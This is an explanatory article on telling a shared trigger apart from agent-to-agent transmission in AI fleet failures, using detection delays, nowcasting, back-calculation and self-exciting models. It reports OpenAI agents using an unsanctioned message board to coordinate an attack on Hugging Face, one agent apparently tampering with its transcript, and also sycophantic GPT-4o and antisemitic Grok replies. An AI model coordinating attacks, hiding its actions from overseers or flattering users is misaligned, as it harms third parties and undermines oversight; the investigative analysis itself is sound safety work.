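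The rule assumes that the delays roughly follow a bell curve. If people instead find failures at random moments, 30 minutes after onset on average, d is also 30 minutes, but they find many of them almost immediately. The first wave would then still rise about a third above the average level. A few very late detections can also make d large even when most cases are in the right place on the curve, so an operator should look at the whole distribution of delays as well as its standard deviation.

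### Scans, searches and shutdowns

Detection delays are not independent when one event reveals many cases at once. Suppose a scan at 2:00 every night finds all the agents that have deleted protected files since the previous scan. Failures that came in hourly waves after Monday's scan all appear at 2:00 on Tuesday. If the outbreak lasts a week and the number of new failures doubles every day, the curve has a spike every 24 hours, each twice as tall as the last. The scan schedule creates this spacing, but the curve looks like a textbook propagated outbreak with a serial interval of one day.

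If the log has no onset times, the operator knows only that each failure happened between one daily scan and the next, so the bars should be 24 hours wide. According to *Nowcast-It*, a guide to correcting for reporting delays, epidemiologists mostly use weekly intervals, partly because health services similarly report daily cases in batches. Wider bars remove the false spikes but also hide real waves less than a few days apart.

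Searching the logs for missed cases can create a false second wave when cases are plotted by detection time. Suppose a faulty update makes 200 agents fail at about 10:00. Users complain about 40 of them over the next hour, and at 14:00 the operator searches the logs and finds the other 160. The curve has one peak if the cases are plotted by onset, but plotting them by detection time produces a wave of 40 and then a wave of 160, as if each early case had caused four more.

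Even a curve of onsets can mislead if the share of failures found changes. If the operator finds 30 per cent of failures before the first alert and 90 per cent afterwards, a steady failure rate appears to triple. Searching the whole period again with the same method corrects this. A constant share doesn't affect the estimated reproduction number, because it multiplies both sides of the renewal equation and cancels out. *Fast, Frequentist Estimation of Epidemic Reproduction Numbers* (Goldwasser, Tibshirani and Bilinski, 2026) uses this property, and cites an estimate that the United States detected 13 per cent of COVID-19 infections up to September 2020.

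Missed cases can make the serial interval look longer than it is, even when the share of cases detected stays constant. If agent A infects B, B infects C and nobody finds B, an investigator may conclude that A infected C directly and count two serial intervals as one.

A shutdown removes the end of the curve. The faulty update in the earlier example had a median incubation period of 60 minutes and a dispersion factor of 1.5. If the operator stops every agent 50 minutes after the update, only a third of them have failed. The curve shows only a rise, which could be mistaken for the early growth of a propagated outbreak. If the operator waits until 70 minutes, 65 per cent have failed and the curve shows the peak but not the long tail.

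Epidemiologists face a similar problem when treatment prevents cases. *Estimating the Location and Spatial Extent of a Covert Anthrax Release* describes how researchers used the 2001 US anthrax cases to estimate how large the outbreak would have been if nobody exposed had been treated.

### Missing recent cases and nowcasting

During an outbreak, the last few bars of the curve are too low because some cases have begun but nobody has found them yet. Statisticians call this right truncation. It makes even a steady or growing outbreak seem to be ending.

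Nowcasting estimates the missing cases. It first uses older cases to work out what share the operator normally finds within one hour of onset, two hours and so on. It then divides each recent count by the share that should have been found by now. The table shows a fleet in which 20 agents fail every hour, as the operator sees it at noon.

| Hour of onset | Cases found by noon | Share normally found by then | Estimated cases | Standard deviation of estimate |
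|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8:00–9:00 | 20 | 100% | 20 | 0 |
| 9:00–10:00 | 18 | 90% | 20 | 1.5 |
| 10:00–11:00 | 12 | 60% | 20 | 3.7 |
| 11:00–12:00 | 5 | 25% | 20 | 7.7 |

The raw counts fall from 20 to 5, although the outbreak itself has not changed. The standard deviations come from a formula in *Bayesian back-calculation and nowcasting for line list data during the COVID-19 pandemic*, which draws the number of undiscovered cases from a negative binomial distribution. The estimate for the last hour is so uncertain that an operator could hardly use it to tell a steady outbreak from one that had grown or shrunk by a third. If the operator had found no cases from that hour, the method would have estimated zero, because it divides the number of cases found by the share expected to have been found by then.

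Right truncation also makes detection look faster than it is, because a failure that began an hour ago can be in the data only if someone found it within an hour. The nowcast then adds too few cases. To avoid this, Jahja and colleagues estimate how common long delays are using only cases old enough to have shown them. They use recent cases only to compare short delays with one another.

Nowcasting also assumes that detection continues at its usual speed. If an operator starts searching every hour after a first alert, they will find cases much faster than before, and dividing by the old shares would greatly exaggerate the outbreak. The negative binomial method can be limited to cases since a change in reporting, but at first there will be very few.

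Health agencies in the United States, Britain, Germany and the Netherlands use nowcasts for some diseases. *Baseline nowcasting methods for handling delays in epidemiological data* describes these cases as exceptions, since most agencies that could use nowcasts either show uncorrected data or leave out the latest dates. An operator who wants to know whether a curve has waves can reasonably leave out the last few bars, because a nowcast of the last bar adds almost no information about the curve's shape.

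### Back-calculation

If the operator knows only when people detected the failures, back-calculation, also called deconvolution, can estimate when they began. It relies on the relation:

expected y(t) = p(0)x(t) + p(1)x(t − 1) + p(2)x(t − 2) + …

Here y(t) is the number of cases detected in hour t, x(t) is the number that began in hour t, and p(k) is the share of cases that people detect k hours after onset. The operator first estimates the shares from cases whose onset and detection times are both known. The operator then proposes an onset curve, spreads each hour's cases forward according to the shares, and compares the result with the actual detections. If they differ too much, the operator adjusts the curve to reduce the differences and compares again, repeating until the match is good enough. *Estimation and worldwide monitoring of the effective reproductive number of SARS-CoV-2* uses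 an algorithm of this kind, called Richardson–Lucy.

Estimating an onset curve that matches the detections too closely amplifies noise. Suppose people detect half of all failures in the hour they happen and half in the next hour. Each hour's detections, y(t), are then the average of that hour's onsets, x(t), and the previous hour's, so the operator can calculate the onsets exactly as x(t) = 2y(t) − x(t − 1). In the table, 20 agents fail every hour, but by chance people detect two extra cases in the third hour.

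| Hour | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True onsets | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Detections | 20 | 20 | 22 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Back-calculated onsets | 20 | 20 | 24 | 16 | 24 | 16 |

The calculation accounts for the two extra detections by adding four onsets in the third hour. Half of those should have been detected in the fourth hour but were not, so the calculation subtracts four onsets there, and the error continues to alternate. The two extra detections therefore produce a series of waves in the estimated onsets, a pattern that would suggest transmission.

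Variable detection delays flatten rapid rises and falls in the curve much more than slow ones, so correcting for the delays means magnifying the rapid changes more. With a serial interval of 60 minutes and normally distributed delays, the correction has to magnify the waves about 9 times if the standard deviation of the delays is 20 minutes, and about 140 times if it is 30. It also magnifies any chance variation with the same spacing as the waves by the same factor.

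The usual remedy is to favour smooth curves. Jahja and colleagues add a penalty for roughness. They choose its strength by hiding every third value of the onset curve, filling each gap from its neighbours and checking how well the result predicts the reported cases. *Estimation and worldwide monitoring* smooths the case counts first. *Dynamics-informed deconvolutional neural networks for super-resolution identification of regime changes* (2022) mentions a third approach, stopping the repeated adjustments early. But smoothing strong enough to remove false waves can also remove real ones. Before trusting a back-calculated wave, an operator could simulate single-peaked outbreaks with the same delays and number of cases, and check how often the method produces extra waves.

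Two simpler corrections are common. One moves the curve back by the average delay, which puts it in roughly the right place but leaves it just as blurred. The other subtracts a random delay from each detection time. *Practical considerations for measuring the effective reproductive number, Rt* shows the flaw in subtracting random delays with 1,000 simulated people infected at the same moment. The real delays spread out their detection times, and subtracting random ones spreads them out further. In the example with d at 20 minutes, this would add d² a second time and reduce the limit from about five waves to one. The paper finds that shifting the curve is better than subtracting random delays, and that deconvolution recovers peaks most accurately if the delays are known.

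### Rebuilding the times of agents' actions

Investigators of agent failures can sometimes recover onset times from other evidence in the log. In July 2026, OpenAI agents used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated the incident. The transcripts they received had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) explain how they estimated the missing times.

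The investigators first looked for moments when an agent learned the real time, for example by running a command that prints the date or by receiving a new web response that included the time. A program extracted these clock readings and discarded any that conflicted with the transcript's start and end times or with the order of events. Between two readings, the investigators assumed that every entry in the transcript took equally long. If an agent saw 10:00 at entry 100 and 10:10 at entry 140, they would date entry 120 to 10:05. This estimate can be wrong when one action is very slow. If entry 101 was a nine-minute download, entry 120 happened at about 10:09.

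The investigators extended the line before the first reading or after the last only if at least four nearby readings fitted it well. Otherwise they interpolated to the transcript's start or end time. They sometimes also used the time of an agent's first post on the message board to help with the early part of its transcript.

The method was tested by hiding one clock reading at a time and estimating it from the others. Across about 139,000 such checks, the median error was about 12 seconds. Ninety per cent of the estimates were within about a minute of the hidden reading, and 99.8 per cent were within five minutes. The largest error was about nine hours, but the fifth largest was only about 20 minutes.

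These checks overstate the accuracy for ordinary actions, because clock readings tend to cluster, so a hidden reading usually had others close by. The investigators therefore asked OpenAI for the true times of 20 actions. The ten clock readings were accurate to within seconds, and the estimates for the ten actions between readings were accurate to within a few minutes. Wijk and colleagues warn that estimates could be wrong by hours where readings are sparse, or near the start or end of a transcript. This is a particular problem for dating onset, because an agent may first encounter the cause of a failure early in its run.

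Errors in onset times blur waves just as variable detection delays do. If the errors followed a bell curve and 90 per cent of them were under a minute, their standard deviation, d, would be about 36 seconds, and waves less than about 73 seconds apart would merge. If the serial interval's standard deviation is a sixth of its mean, at most nine waves can be distinguished even when onset times have no errors. With errors, keeping eight waves distinct requires a mean serial interval of at least six times d, or about 3.6 minutes. If d is two minutes, which may be more realistic for actions between clock readings, waves less than four minutes apart merge, and keeping eight distinct requires a mean interval of at least 12 minutes.

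The reconstructed times could therefore separate waves an hour apart very well and waves 10 to 15 minutes apart fairly well. They could separate waves a few minutes apart only where agents checked the time often, and they were too coarse to show the 20-second serial interval in the earlier example. The message board had its own timestamps, some recorded to the millisecond, so it may be possible to measure intervals between posts more precisely than intervals between other actions.

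The rare large errors would hardly affect the waves, but they could mislead an investigator looking for the first case. One agent appeared to have tampered with its transcript before the message board existed. Wijk and colleagues think this is an error, and suggest that the transcript was out of order, the estimated time was far off, or the event was not tampering.

### How much of the outbreak was in the sample

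OpenAI first gave the investigators about 80 transcripts, then about 200 more that it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. To check how complete this sample of about 285 was, the investigators picked 100 messages from the board at random and looked for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the investigators could trace only three of those to the agents that wrote them. OpenAI repeated the check with about 300 messages about the attack and traced 25 per cent. Allowing for agents that the search had missed, OpenAI estimated that the sample contained roughly 30 per cent of the activity.

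OpenAI then searched for every agent that had used the main board and provided 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. This brought the total to about 1,300. In a new sample of 100 messages, the investigators found the exact action behind 93 and the probable author of six more. They concluded that the agents in their transcript collection produced well over 95 per cent of the board's activity, and that the transcripts contained a bit over 90 per cent of it.

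A random 30 per cent sample would have kept the general shape of the curve, with more noise. But the first transcripts came from a search for signs of intrusion, which could easily miss agents that had only read the board or passed on a message. Coverage matters even more for tracing who influenced whom. If each case has a 30 per cent chance of being in the sample, independently of the others, the sample will include both agents in a transmission pair only 9 per cent of the time, and every agent in a chain of four less than 1 per cent of the time. With a 95 per cent chance, the figures are 90 and 81 per cent.

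Even the larger sample has gaps in time. Some activity disappeared when an agent's container, the isolated environment it worked in, was reset to an earlier state. Wijk and colleagues estimate that this removed 3 to 4 per cent of the activity that came after agents had found the board. Some transcripts also seem to end too early, since three of the sampled messages appeared 30 minutes to three and a half hours after the transcripts of the agents that wrote them stopped.

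Many agents stopped at around 01:30 UTC on 12 July, including all 11 that the investigators' AI classifier had ranked as the main coordinators of the attack. They came from batches with different start times, and the investigators do not know why they stopped. A fall in new cases after then could mean only that fewer agents were running.

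## Can a statistical test on onset times tell the two apart?

An operator who knows the exact onset time of every case may still be unable to tell a shared trigger from transmission. Two well-known random processes, one with contagion and one without, match in the probability they give to any possible record of failures. A test can separate the two processes only with an extra assumption, such as how long a failure takes to pass between agents, or another kind of record, such as what each agent had read.

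### Contagion and an unknown shared rate

Greenwood and Yule (1920), in *An Inquiry into the Nature of Frequency Distributions Representative of Multiple Happenings*, analysed accidents among munitions workers. Of 648 women who worked on high-explosive shells for five weeks, 26 had three or more accidents, compared with about eight expected if all had faced the same constant risk. Greenwood and Yule considered two explanations. An accident might change a worker's risk of having another, or some workers might have been at higher risk from the start. To model the second, they assumed that the workers' risks followed a gamma distribution, a skewed curve that allows only positive values. The resulting formula, now called the negative binomial distribution, predicted 21 women with three or more accidents.

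The good fit does not show that the women's risks differed from the start. *Power-law distributions, the h-index, and Google Scholar (GS) citations* (2014) reports that Eggenberger and Pólya derived the same distribution in 1923, using data on smallpox deaths in Switzerland, by assuming that each event changes the probability of the next. In 1943 the mathematician William Feller called their mechanism "true contagion" and Greenwood and Yule's "apparent contagion". He pointed out that you cannot tell from a negative binomial distribution which mechanism produced it.

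The problem extends from the total number of events to their timing. Pfeifer's encyclopedia entry *Pólya-Lundberg Process* describes a process that one can construct either way. In the contagious version, usually called the Pólya process, the rate of new failures after n failures by time t is:

rate = (a + n) / (b + t)

Here a and b are constants. Each failure raises the rate by 1/(b + t), and the rate falls slowly while nothing fails.

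In the version without contagion, a gamma-mixed Poisson process, failures happen independently at a constant rate unknown to the operator. Before any failures, the operator's uncertainty about this rate follows a gamma distribution with mean a/b. After n failures by time t, Bayes' rule gives an expected rate of (a + n)/(b + t), the same as in the Pólya process.

Suppose a is 1 and b is 10 hours, so the expected rate starts at 0.1 failures per hour. If five agents fail in the first two hours, the expected rate rises to (1 + 5)/(10 + 2), or 0.5 per hour. In the Pólya process, the five failures have made further failures more likely. In the mixed Poisson process, the fleet has not changed, but the operator has learned that its failure rate is probably higher than expected. *Information-based models for finance and insurance* (2010) draws the same contrast for a related process, in which the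 rate jumps after each event because of Bayesian updating.

The exact times of the failures don't help either. In both processes, the probability density of n failures at a particular set of times is:

bᵃ × a(a + 1)…(a + n − 1) / (b + t)ᵃ⁺ⁿ

The formula includes the number of failures and the length of the record, but not when each failure happened. Given that five agents failed in two hours, any set of five times is as likely as any other. The falling rate between failures exactly cancels contagion's tendency to bunch failures towards the end.

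More data of the same kind do not distinguish the two processes. If the operator watches the fleet for 1,000 hours and sees 500 failures, the expected rate is 501/1,010, or about 0.5 per hour, under either process. Watching 100 similar fleets would give better estimates of a and b, but the spread of counts across the fleets would be the same under both processes.

An experiment could tell the two processes apart. If the operator deliberately makes one more agent fail in a test fleet after the first five failures, the rate rises from 6/12 to 7/12 per hour in the Pólya process but doesn't change in the mixed Poisson process. The difference is only one failure every 12 hours, so the operator would need many test fleets to detect it.

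### Adding a typical delay

The Pólya process is an unusual kind of contagion because it has no serial interval. Each failure immediately raises the rate of further failures, and its effect never completely disappears. If failures instead tend to cause others after a typical delay, the onset times contain evidence of transmission.

Self-exciting models, also called Hawkes processes, include such a delay. Seismologists use them for earthquakes and aftershocks. In the notation of the renewal equation, the rate of failures is:

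λ(t) = μ + R Σ w(t − tᵢ)

Here μ is the background rate of failures that no earlier failure caused, the tᵢ are the times of earlier failures, and w is the distribution of the serial interval. R is the reproduction number, also called the branching ratio in these models. If μ is two failures per hour and R is 0.5, the average rate settles at 2/(1 − 0.5), or four per hour, and earlier failures cause half of all failures.

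A program fits the model by searching for the values of μ, R and w that make the observed times most probable. If the serial interval is usually about 20 minutes, transmission produces more pairs of failures about 20 minutes apart than independent failures would. A model of a fleet needs one correction that a model of earthquakes does not, because each agent can become a case only once.

The estimate of R also depends on getting the background rate right. If a faulty update makes 200 agents fail independently, every failure belongs to the background, and the background rate rises and falls as the agents' incubation periods end. A model with a constant background rate can fit that peak only by treating early failures as the cause of later ones, so its estimate of R would be above zero even though no failure spread from one agent to another.

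### False contagion in financial markets

Researchers have debated this problem in detail for financial markets. *Critical reflexivity in financial markets* (Hardiman, Bercot and Bouchaud, 2013) fitted a self-exciting model to price changes in futures on the S&P 500 share index from 1998 to 2011 and found a branching ratio close to one throughout, which would mean that earlier price changes had triggered nearly all later ones.

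In *Apparent criticality and calibration issues in the Hawkes self-excited point process model*, Filimonov and Sornette (2013) showed that a changing background could produce the same result. They simulated independent events at each trading day's average rate of price changes, so the true branching ratio was zero. Yet fitting the model to two months of simulated data at a time gave estimates close to one for most of 1998 to 2012. The estimates stayed above 0.8 when they left out days with unusually short trading hours. The model had treated the extra events on busy days as chains of triggered events, and a standard test did not reject this fit.

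Modest changes in the background rate can greatly inflate the estimated branching ratio. Filimonov and Sornette joined two simulated series with a true branching ratio of 0.5 and background rates that differed by 40 per cent, and the estimate was 0.9. With a difference of 60 per cent, it rose to 1. The background rate of agent failures can easily vary this much, since schedules and batch launches change how many agents are running.

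Inaccurate timestamps can have a similar effect. In another simulation, independent events happened at an average of seven per second, but the recording system bundled them once a second. Spreading each bundle at random over a millisecond, as an analyst might do to separate tied times, gave a branching ratio of about 0.86. An operator who uses logging times could make the same mistake if machines send records to a central log in batches.

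A test can also underestimate how many events were triggered by earlier ones. Filimonov and Sornette's earlier work had used a model with a short memory and 30-minute windows, and found a lower branching ratio that rose over the years. Hardiman and colleagues simulated events with a true branching ratio of one, where some effects lasted much longer than 30 minutes. The short-memory method gave estimates below one that rose over the years, much like the earlier results. Each group had now reproduced the other's finding from simulated data in which it was false. An operator who looks only for quick transmission could likewise miss a bad note that agents read days later.

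Hardiman and Bouchaud (2014), in *Branching ratio approximation for the self-exciting Hawkes process*, proposed a simpler estimate that does not require choosing a shape for w. It uses the mean and variance of the number of events in equal windows of time:

R ≈ 1 − √(mean / variance)

If events happen independently at a constant rate, the variance equals the mean and the estimated branching ratio is zero. The formula attributes any variance above the mean to triggering. With long windows, the market data again gave a branching ratio close to one.

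This estimate can still be wrong when the background rate changes. Suppose that agents fail independently, at an average of five per hour during the night and 20 per hour during the day, with 12 hours of each. The hourly counts have a mean of 12.5 and a variance of 68.75, so the formula gives a branching ratio of 0.57. The operator would conclude that more than half the failures were caused by earlier ones, although none were. Hardiman and Bouchaud acknowledge that their conclusion about markets holds only if a self-exciting model describes the markets exactly.

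Wehrli, Wheatley and Sornette (2021), in *Scale-, time- and asset-dependence of Hawkes process estimates*, found that window size made little difference to estimates for the same futures and the euro–dollar exchange rate. The high estimates had previously seemed to depend on fitting long periods.

### Doctors, a new drug and its advertising

The same problem arose in *Medical Innovation*, a study by Coleman, Katz and Menzel of how doctors adopted the antibiotic tetracycline. Social scientists often cited it as evidence that doctors had influenced one another. In *Social Contagion and Innovation*, Burt (1987) reanalyzed the study's data and concluded that contagion was not the dominant factor.

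In *Medical Innovation Revisited*, Van den Bulte and Lilien (2001) argued that earlier analyses had confused contagion with marketing. They examined what doctors knew about tetracycline and how drug companies promoted it, and found no reason to expect contagion. They then added newly collected advertising data to the original data on doctors, and reported that the contagion effects disappeared once the analysis took marketing into account.

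Advertising can look like contagion because it reaches many doctors over the same period. If a campaign persuades some doctors in March and others in April, the April adopters follow the March adopters whether or not the two groups have spoken. A change to the instructions that all agents in a fleet receive could have the same effect. Agents would fail one after another as each reached a task to which the new instructions applied, and an analyst whose model left out the change could attribute the later failures to the earlier ones.

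Contagion sometimes remains after controlling for a shared cause. Iyengar et al. (2011), in *Opinion Leadership and Social Contagion in New Product Diffusion*, found contagion in the adoption of another product after controlling for marketing and other possible causes. Its strength depended partly on how much the earlier adopters used the product. *The Role of Targeted Communication and Contagion in Product Adoption* found effects of both marketing and contagion among doctors in Manhattan, and the contagion effect persisted after controls for time, individual salespeople and local market conditions. The tetracycline result is therefore a reason to include the shared cause in the analysis, but not to assume that contagion is always an illusion.

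### Assumptions that make a test possible

Sornette (2026), in *Transient Supercriticality in Hawkes Processes*, tested how well a self-exciting model can distinguish a burst of triggering from a surge in the background rate. Most of the simulated records contained a few hundred events. Each event normally triggered an average of 0.65 others. In one scenario, this average rose temporarily to 1.35, while in the other it stayed at 0.65 and the background rate rose fivefold for the same length of time.

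The delays between events can separate these explanations, because triggered events tend to follow their causes after a characteristic interval. The total rate of events is not enough, since a suitable change in either the background or the triggering can produce the same curve. In these simulations, the delays vary so much that successive generations would not form visible waves (the standard deviation equals the mean). A model that uses the delays can still detect transmission when the curve looks smooth.

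The test asked whether the branching ratio had risen above one, and its accuracy depended on the average delay that it used:

| Average delay in the test | Triggering bursts detected | False alarms from a background surge | Factor by which a detection multiplies the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 79% | 4% | 20 |
| Estimated from the same data | 65% | 4% | 16 |
| Twice the true value | 83% | 34% | 2.4 |
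| Half the true value | 46% | 0 in 100 runs | Uncertain, but probably large |

The last column divides the detection rate by the false-alarm rate. A detection would be strong evidence of a burst of triggering if the model used the correct delay, but much weaker evidence if the delay were twice the true one, because the model would then often attribute background events to earlier failures. An operator should therefore measure the serial interval separately, perhaps by letting test agents read one another's notes.

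Sornette also compared two explanations, a burst of triggering and a background surge, each with the same number of adjustable values. False alarms fell from 2.5 to 0.5 per cent, but detections also fell, from 78 to 71 per cent. The comparison misclassified 12.5 per cent of the real triggering bursts as background surges. An operator should similarly compare a transmission model with a shared-trigger model, rather than only check whether the transmission model fits.

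The background must also change more slowly than failures spread. If agents pass a failure on within 20 seconds and the workload changes over several hours, the two effects have different time scales. If agents read one another's notes once an hour and their work also changes every hour, a test may be unable to tell the effects apart. Sornette concludes that outside information is then needed. For a fleet, this could be a rollout log or a record of how many agents were running.

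The test also needs enough cases. By Sornette's formula, detecting a branching ratio of 1.35 half the time requires about 56 cases during the burst, compared with about 150 for a ratio of 1.2 and about 2,100 for 1.05. In a fleet of 200 agents, weak transmission could easily go undetected. These figures apply to detecting a ratio above one, and a negative result does not rule out transmission with a ratio below one.

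Sornette applied the model to the 2015 outbreak of MERS, a viral respiratory disease, in South Korea, using 135 cases with known onset dates and an independent estimate of the serial interval, which averaged 12.6 days. The model estimated that the imported first case had infected 27.5 people, close to the 26 that contact tracing attributed to him. People who fell ill between 17 and 27 May had infected an estimated 3.9 others each, and those who fell ill later only 0.05. Contact tracing, which covered about three-quarters of the infections, gave minimum figures of 2.5 and 0.10 for the two groups, so the model's estimate for the later group was too low.

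The outbreak tests how well the model assigns infections to different groups of patients, but not whether it can detect a shared trigger. Sornette assumed from the start that every later case came from transmission, because the records showed a single imported case. An operator investigating a fleet usually has no evidence to justify that assumption.

### Did the agent read it before it failed?

If the log records what each agent read, the operator can check whether exposure came before onset. Suppose the suspected channel is a note that a failed agent left in shared memory. An agent that deleted a protected file before reading the note cannot have caught the failure from it. If 30 of the 200 agents that failed did so before receiving anything from another failed agent, at least 30 of the failures must have another cause. This conclusion requires a log that covers every channel, including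 files and websites.

The operator can often establish the order of events even if reconstructed clock times are wrong by several minutes, as long as the entries in each transcript are in the right order. If an agent's transcript shows the note at entry 40 and the deletion at entry 55, the agent read the note before the deletion, and the note's author must have written it before then. The author's transcript can then show that the author failed before writing the note, and therefore before the reader failed.

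An agent that failed because of the note must have read it before failing, but reading it first does not show that the note caused the failure. Suppose the note appears at 9:00 and each agent looks at shared memory at random moments, once an hour on average. By 9:30, 39 per cent of agents have read it, and by 11:00, 86 per cent have. If a faulty update makes some agents fail at 11:00, about 86 per cent of them will have read the note first by coincidence.

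A fairer check compares each case with agents that were running at the same moment and had not failed. If 80 per cent of cases had read the note by the time they failed, compared with 40 per cent of the unaffected agents, the odds of having read it would be six times as high among cases. If both figures were 80 per cent, the fact that most cases read the note before failing would provide no evidence that it mattered.

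Even a large difference can mislead, because agents about to clean up old backups have both a reason to look for notes on backups and more opportunity to delete backups. The result also depends on how onset is defined. An agent might plan the deletion at entry 30, read the note at entry 40 and delete the file at entry 55. It read the note before onset if onset means the first prohibited action, but after onset if onset means adopting the plan.

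### Separate curves for readers and non-readers

The operator can avoid some of these problems by comparing agents that could read the suspected channel with agents that could not. Suppose 120 of the 200 agents can read shared memory and the other 80 cannot. The table shows what the operator might see if a faulty update caused the failures, if they spread through shared memory, or if both happened.

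| Cause | Failures among the 120 with access | Failures among the 80 without access |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty update only | 72 (60%) | 48 (60%) |
| Transmission through shared memory only | 72 (60%) | 0 |
| Both | 72 (60%) | 16 (20%) |

If both happened, the update alone would have caused about 24 failures among the agents with access to shared memory, since it affected 20 per cent of the agents without access. Access to shared memory would account for the other 48. If the cases were independent, the difference of 40 percentage points between the two groups would have a margin of error of about 12 points. The true uncertainty is larger, because cases in a chain of transmission depend on one another.

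The two groups should have separate epidemic curves, with each count divided by the number of agents at risk. If the note mattered, the curves should be similar until it appeared and diverge after agents began reading it. If the agents with access were failing more often before the note appeared, something else must explain at least part of the difference.

The operator can also use the curve for agents without access to the shared memory to estimate how the background rate changed, instead of assuming in a self-exciting model that it was constant. If these agents' failure rate doubled at 10:00, transmission through shared memory is unlikely to explain a similar rise among the other agents.

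It is usually better to group agents by whether they could read the channel than by whether they did, because the agents that opened the note may be the ones whose tasks involved deleting files. Grouping by access can still mislead, since agents with shared memory might run a newer model version or do longer tasks, either of which could make them fail more often.

Studies of people face the same difficulty because friends tend to resemble one another, which sociologists call homophily. *Contagion in Prescribing Behavior Among Networks of Doctors* cites a 2010 working paper by Shalizi and Thomas whose title states that homophily and contagion are "generically confounded" in observational studies of social networks. An operator can reduce this problem by choosing at random, before any incident, which agents have access to shared memory.

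The comparison can still miss transmission. If agents with access to the note copy its bad advice into project files, agents without access may read those files and fail too. The two curves would then be more alike, and the operator would underestimate the note's effect.

A difference between the curves also doesn't show who wrote the note. The operator must check this separately, because a bad instruction that a person saved in shared memory would also affect only the agents with access to it.

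### How much should waves change the operator's mind?

The strength of waves in the onset times as evidence of transmission depends as much on how often a shared trigger produces waves as on how often transmission does. Suppose, for illustration, that an operator initially considers the two causes equally likely, and that waves appear in 60 per cent of transmission outbreaks and 5 per cent of shared-trigger outbreaks. Seeing waves then raises the probability of transmission to 0.60/(0.60 + 0.05), or 92 per cent. If batch launches make waves appear in 30 per cent of shared-trigger outbreaks, the probability rises only to 0.60/(0.60 + 0.30), or 67 per cent.

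The result also depends on the starting probability. If the operator had initially given transmission only a 20 per cent probability, the same waves would raise it to 75 per cent in the fleet without batch launches and 33 per cent in the fleet with them.

Other evidence can change the odds. A 67 per cent probability of transmission means odds of two to one. If the difference between the two groups' curves is ten times as likely under transmission as under a shared trigger, the odds become 20 to one, or about 95 per cent. Multiplying in this way is valid only if the two pieces of evidence are independent under each hypothesis. Multiplying again by the result of a self-exciting model fitted to the same onset times would count much of the evidence from the waves twice.

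The operator can estimate the 30 per cent figure by simulation, using the real launch and waking times from the fleet's log. Each run would expose the agents to an invented shared trigger and draw their incubation periods from tests. After 1,000 runs with different triggers, the share of curves with waves would be an estimate of how often this fleet produces them without transmission.

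## What curves have known shared causes left in deployed AI models?

A shared trigger seldom produced one sharp peak in the failures whose causes developers have documented. A faulty update usually stays in place for hours or weeks and exposes every session that starts in that time, so the curve is closer to that of a continuous common source. Developers have published dates and some percentages for these failures but no complete logs of onset times, so the curves described below are reconstructions.

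### Updates that kept exposing new sessions

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic, so it flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the rollout finished on Friday, and by Sunday the problem was clear. Late that night staff changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives in every conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The Decoder (2025) reported that free users got it back first and that paying users were due to follow later on Tuesday.

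OpenAI did not publish the number of sycophantic conversations. If every new conversation had the same chance of being sycophantic, cases would have climbed from Thursday to Friday and then risen and fallen with daily use over the weekend. They would have dropped after the change to the prompt and again as each group of users got the old version back. This would be a continuous-source curve lasting about five days, with a few early cases because OpenAI had already tested the update on a small number of users.

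A faulty update gives one peak in a fleet of 200 long-running agents because each agent can become a case only once. ChatGPT starts new conversations all the time, so a faulty update can keep producing new cases. If an operator launched 200 new agents every hour and the update made each one fail within minutes, there would be 200 new cases an hour until the rollback.

The exposure was shorter when Grok, xAI's chatbot, began posting antisemitic replies on the social network X. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) dates the faulty update to about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July 2025 and says it was live for 16 hours. The update restored old instructions, including one to match the tone of the post Grok was answering. In a statement that Willison (2025) quotes, xAI said it noticed the replies on the morning of 8 July. The company disabled Grok on X at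 about 3:13 that afternoon.

Every reply after 11 p.m. was exposed, but Grok replies only when a user tags it, so cases probably increased through the morning as more people used X, then stopped abruptly in the afternoon. Publicity may have added to the rise, since The Daily Dot describes users asking Grok to elaborate on its offensive posts and getting worse ones. The hourly curve could have looked like a propagated outbreak cut short by a shutdown, while a daily chart would have shown little more than one tall bar.

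Some of the rise may have been transmission. xAI found that the instructions made Grok reinforce views already present in a thread, including hate speech. Each reply came from a separate run of the model, so if one of Grok's replies was already in the thread, it could have influenced the next run. xAI gave no figures for how often this happened.

The start of the outbreak is uncertain too. The Daily Dot mentions strange posts from as early as 5 July, two days before the update. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reports that xAI had told Grok over the 4 July weekend not to avoid politically incorrect claims. Both changes may have caused offensive posts. An investigator whose case definition covered only posts made after the 7 July update would miss any effect of the earlier change.

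An earlier Grok failure was probably closer to a point source. According to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, someone made an unauthorised change at about 3:15 a.m. on 14 May 2025. Grok then brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions, but stopped within a few hours.

### Three changes to a coding agent

The best-dated case involving agents is from 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints about its coding agent and two related products to three separate changes:

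| Change | Started | Ended | Which sessions | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default | 4 March | 7 April | Those on the default setting | Agent seemed less intelligent |
| Bug that kept deleting the agent's earlier reasoning | 26 March | 10 April | Those left idle for over an hour | Forgetfulness, repetition, odd choices of tool |
| Instruction to write less | 16 April | 20 April | Those using any of three models | Worse code |

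The three changes began 22 and 21 days apart. Someone who saw only the curve could have inferred a serial interval of three weeks, but Anthropic had made the changes for unrelated reasons and no agent had influenced another.

The first two faults overlapped for 12 days, so the number of affected sessions probably rose in two steps and then fell in two steps. No fault was active for the next six days, and then the third caused a short final wave. A curve of complaints would be less distinct, because users take different amounts of time to notice and report a decline. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) notes that the symptoms varied widely depending on when people used the agent and which features they relied on.

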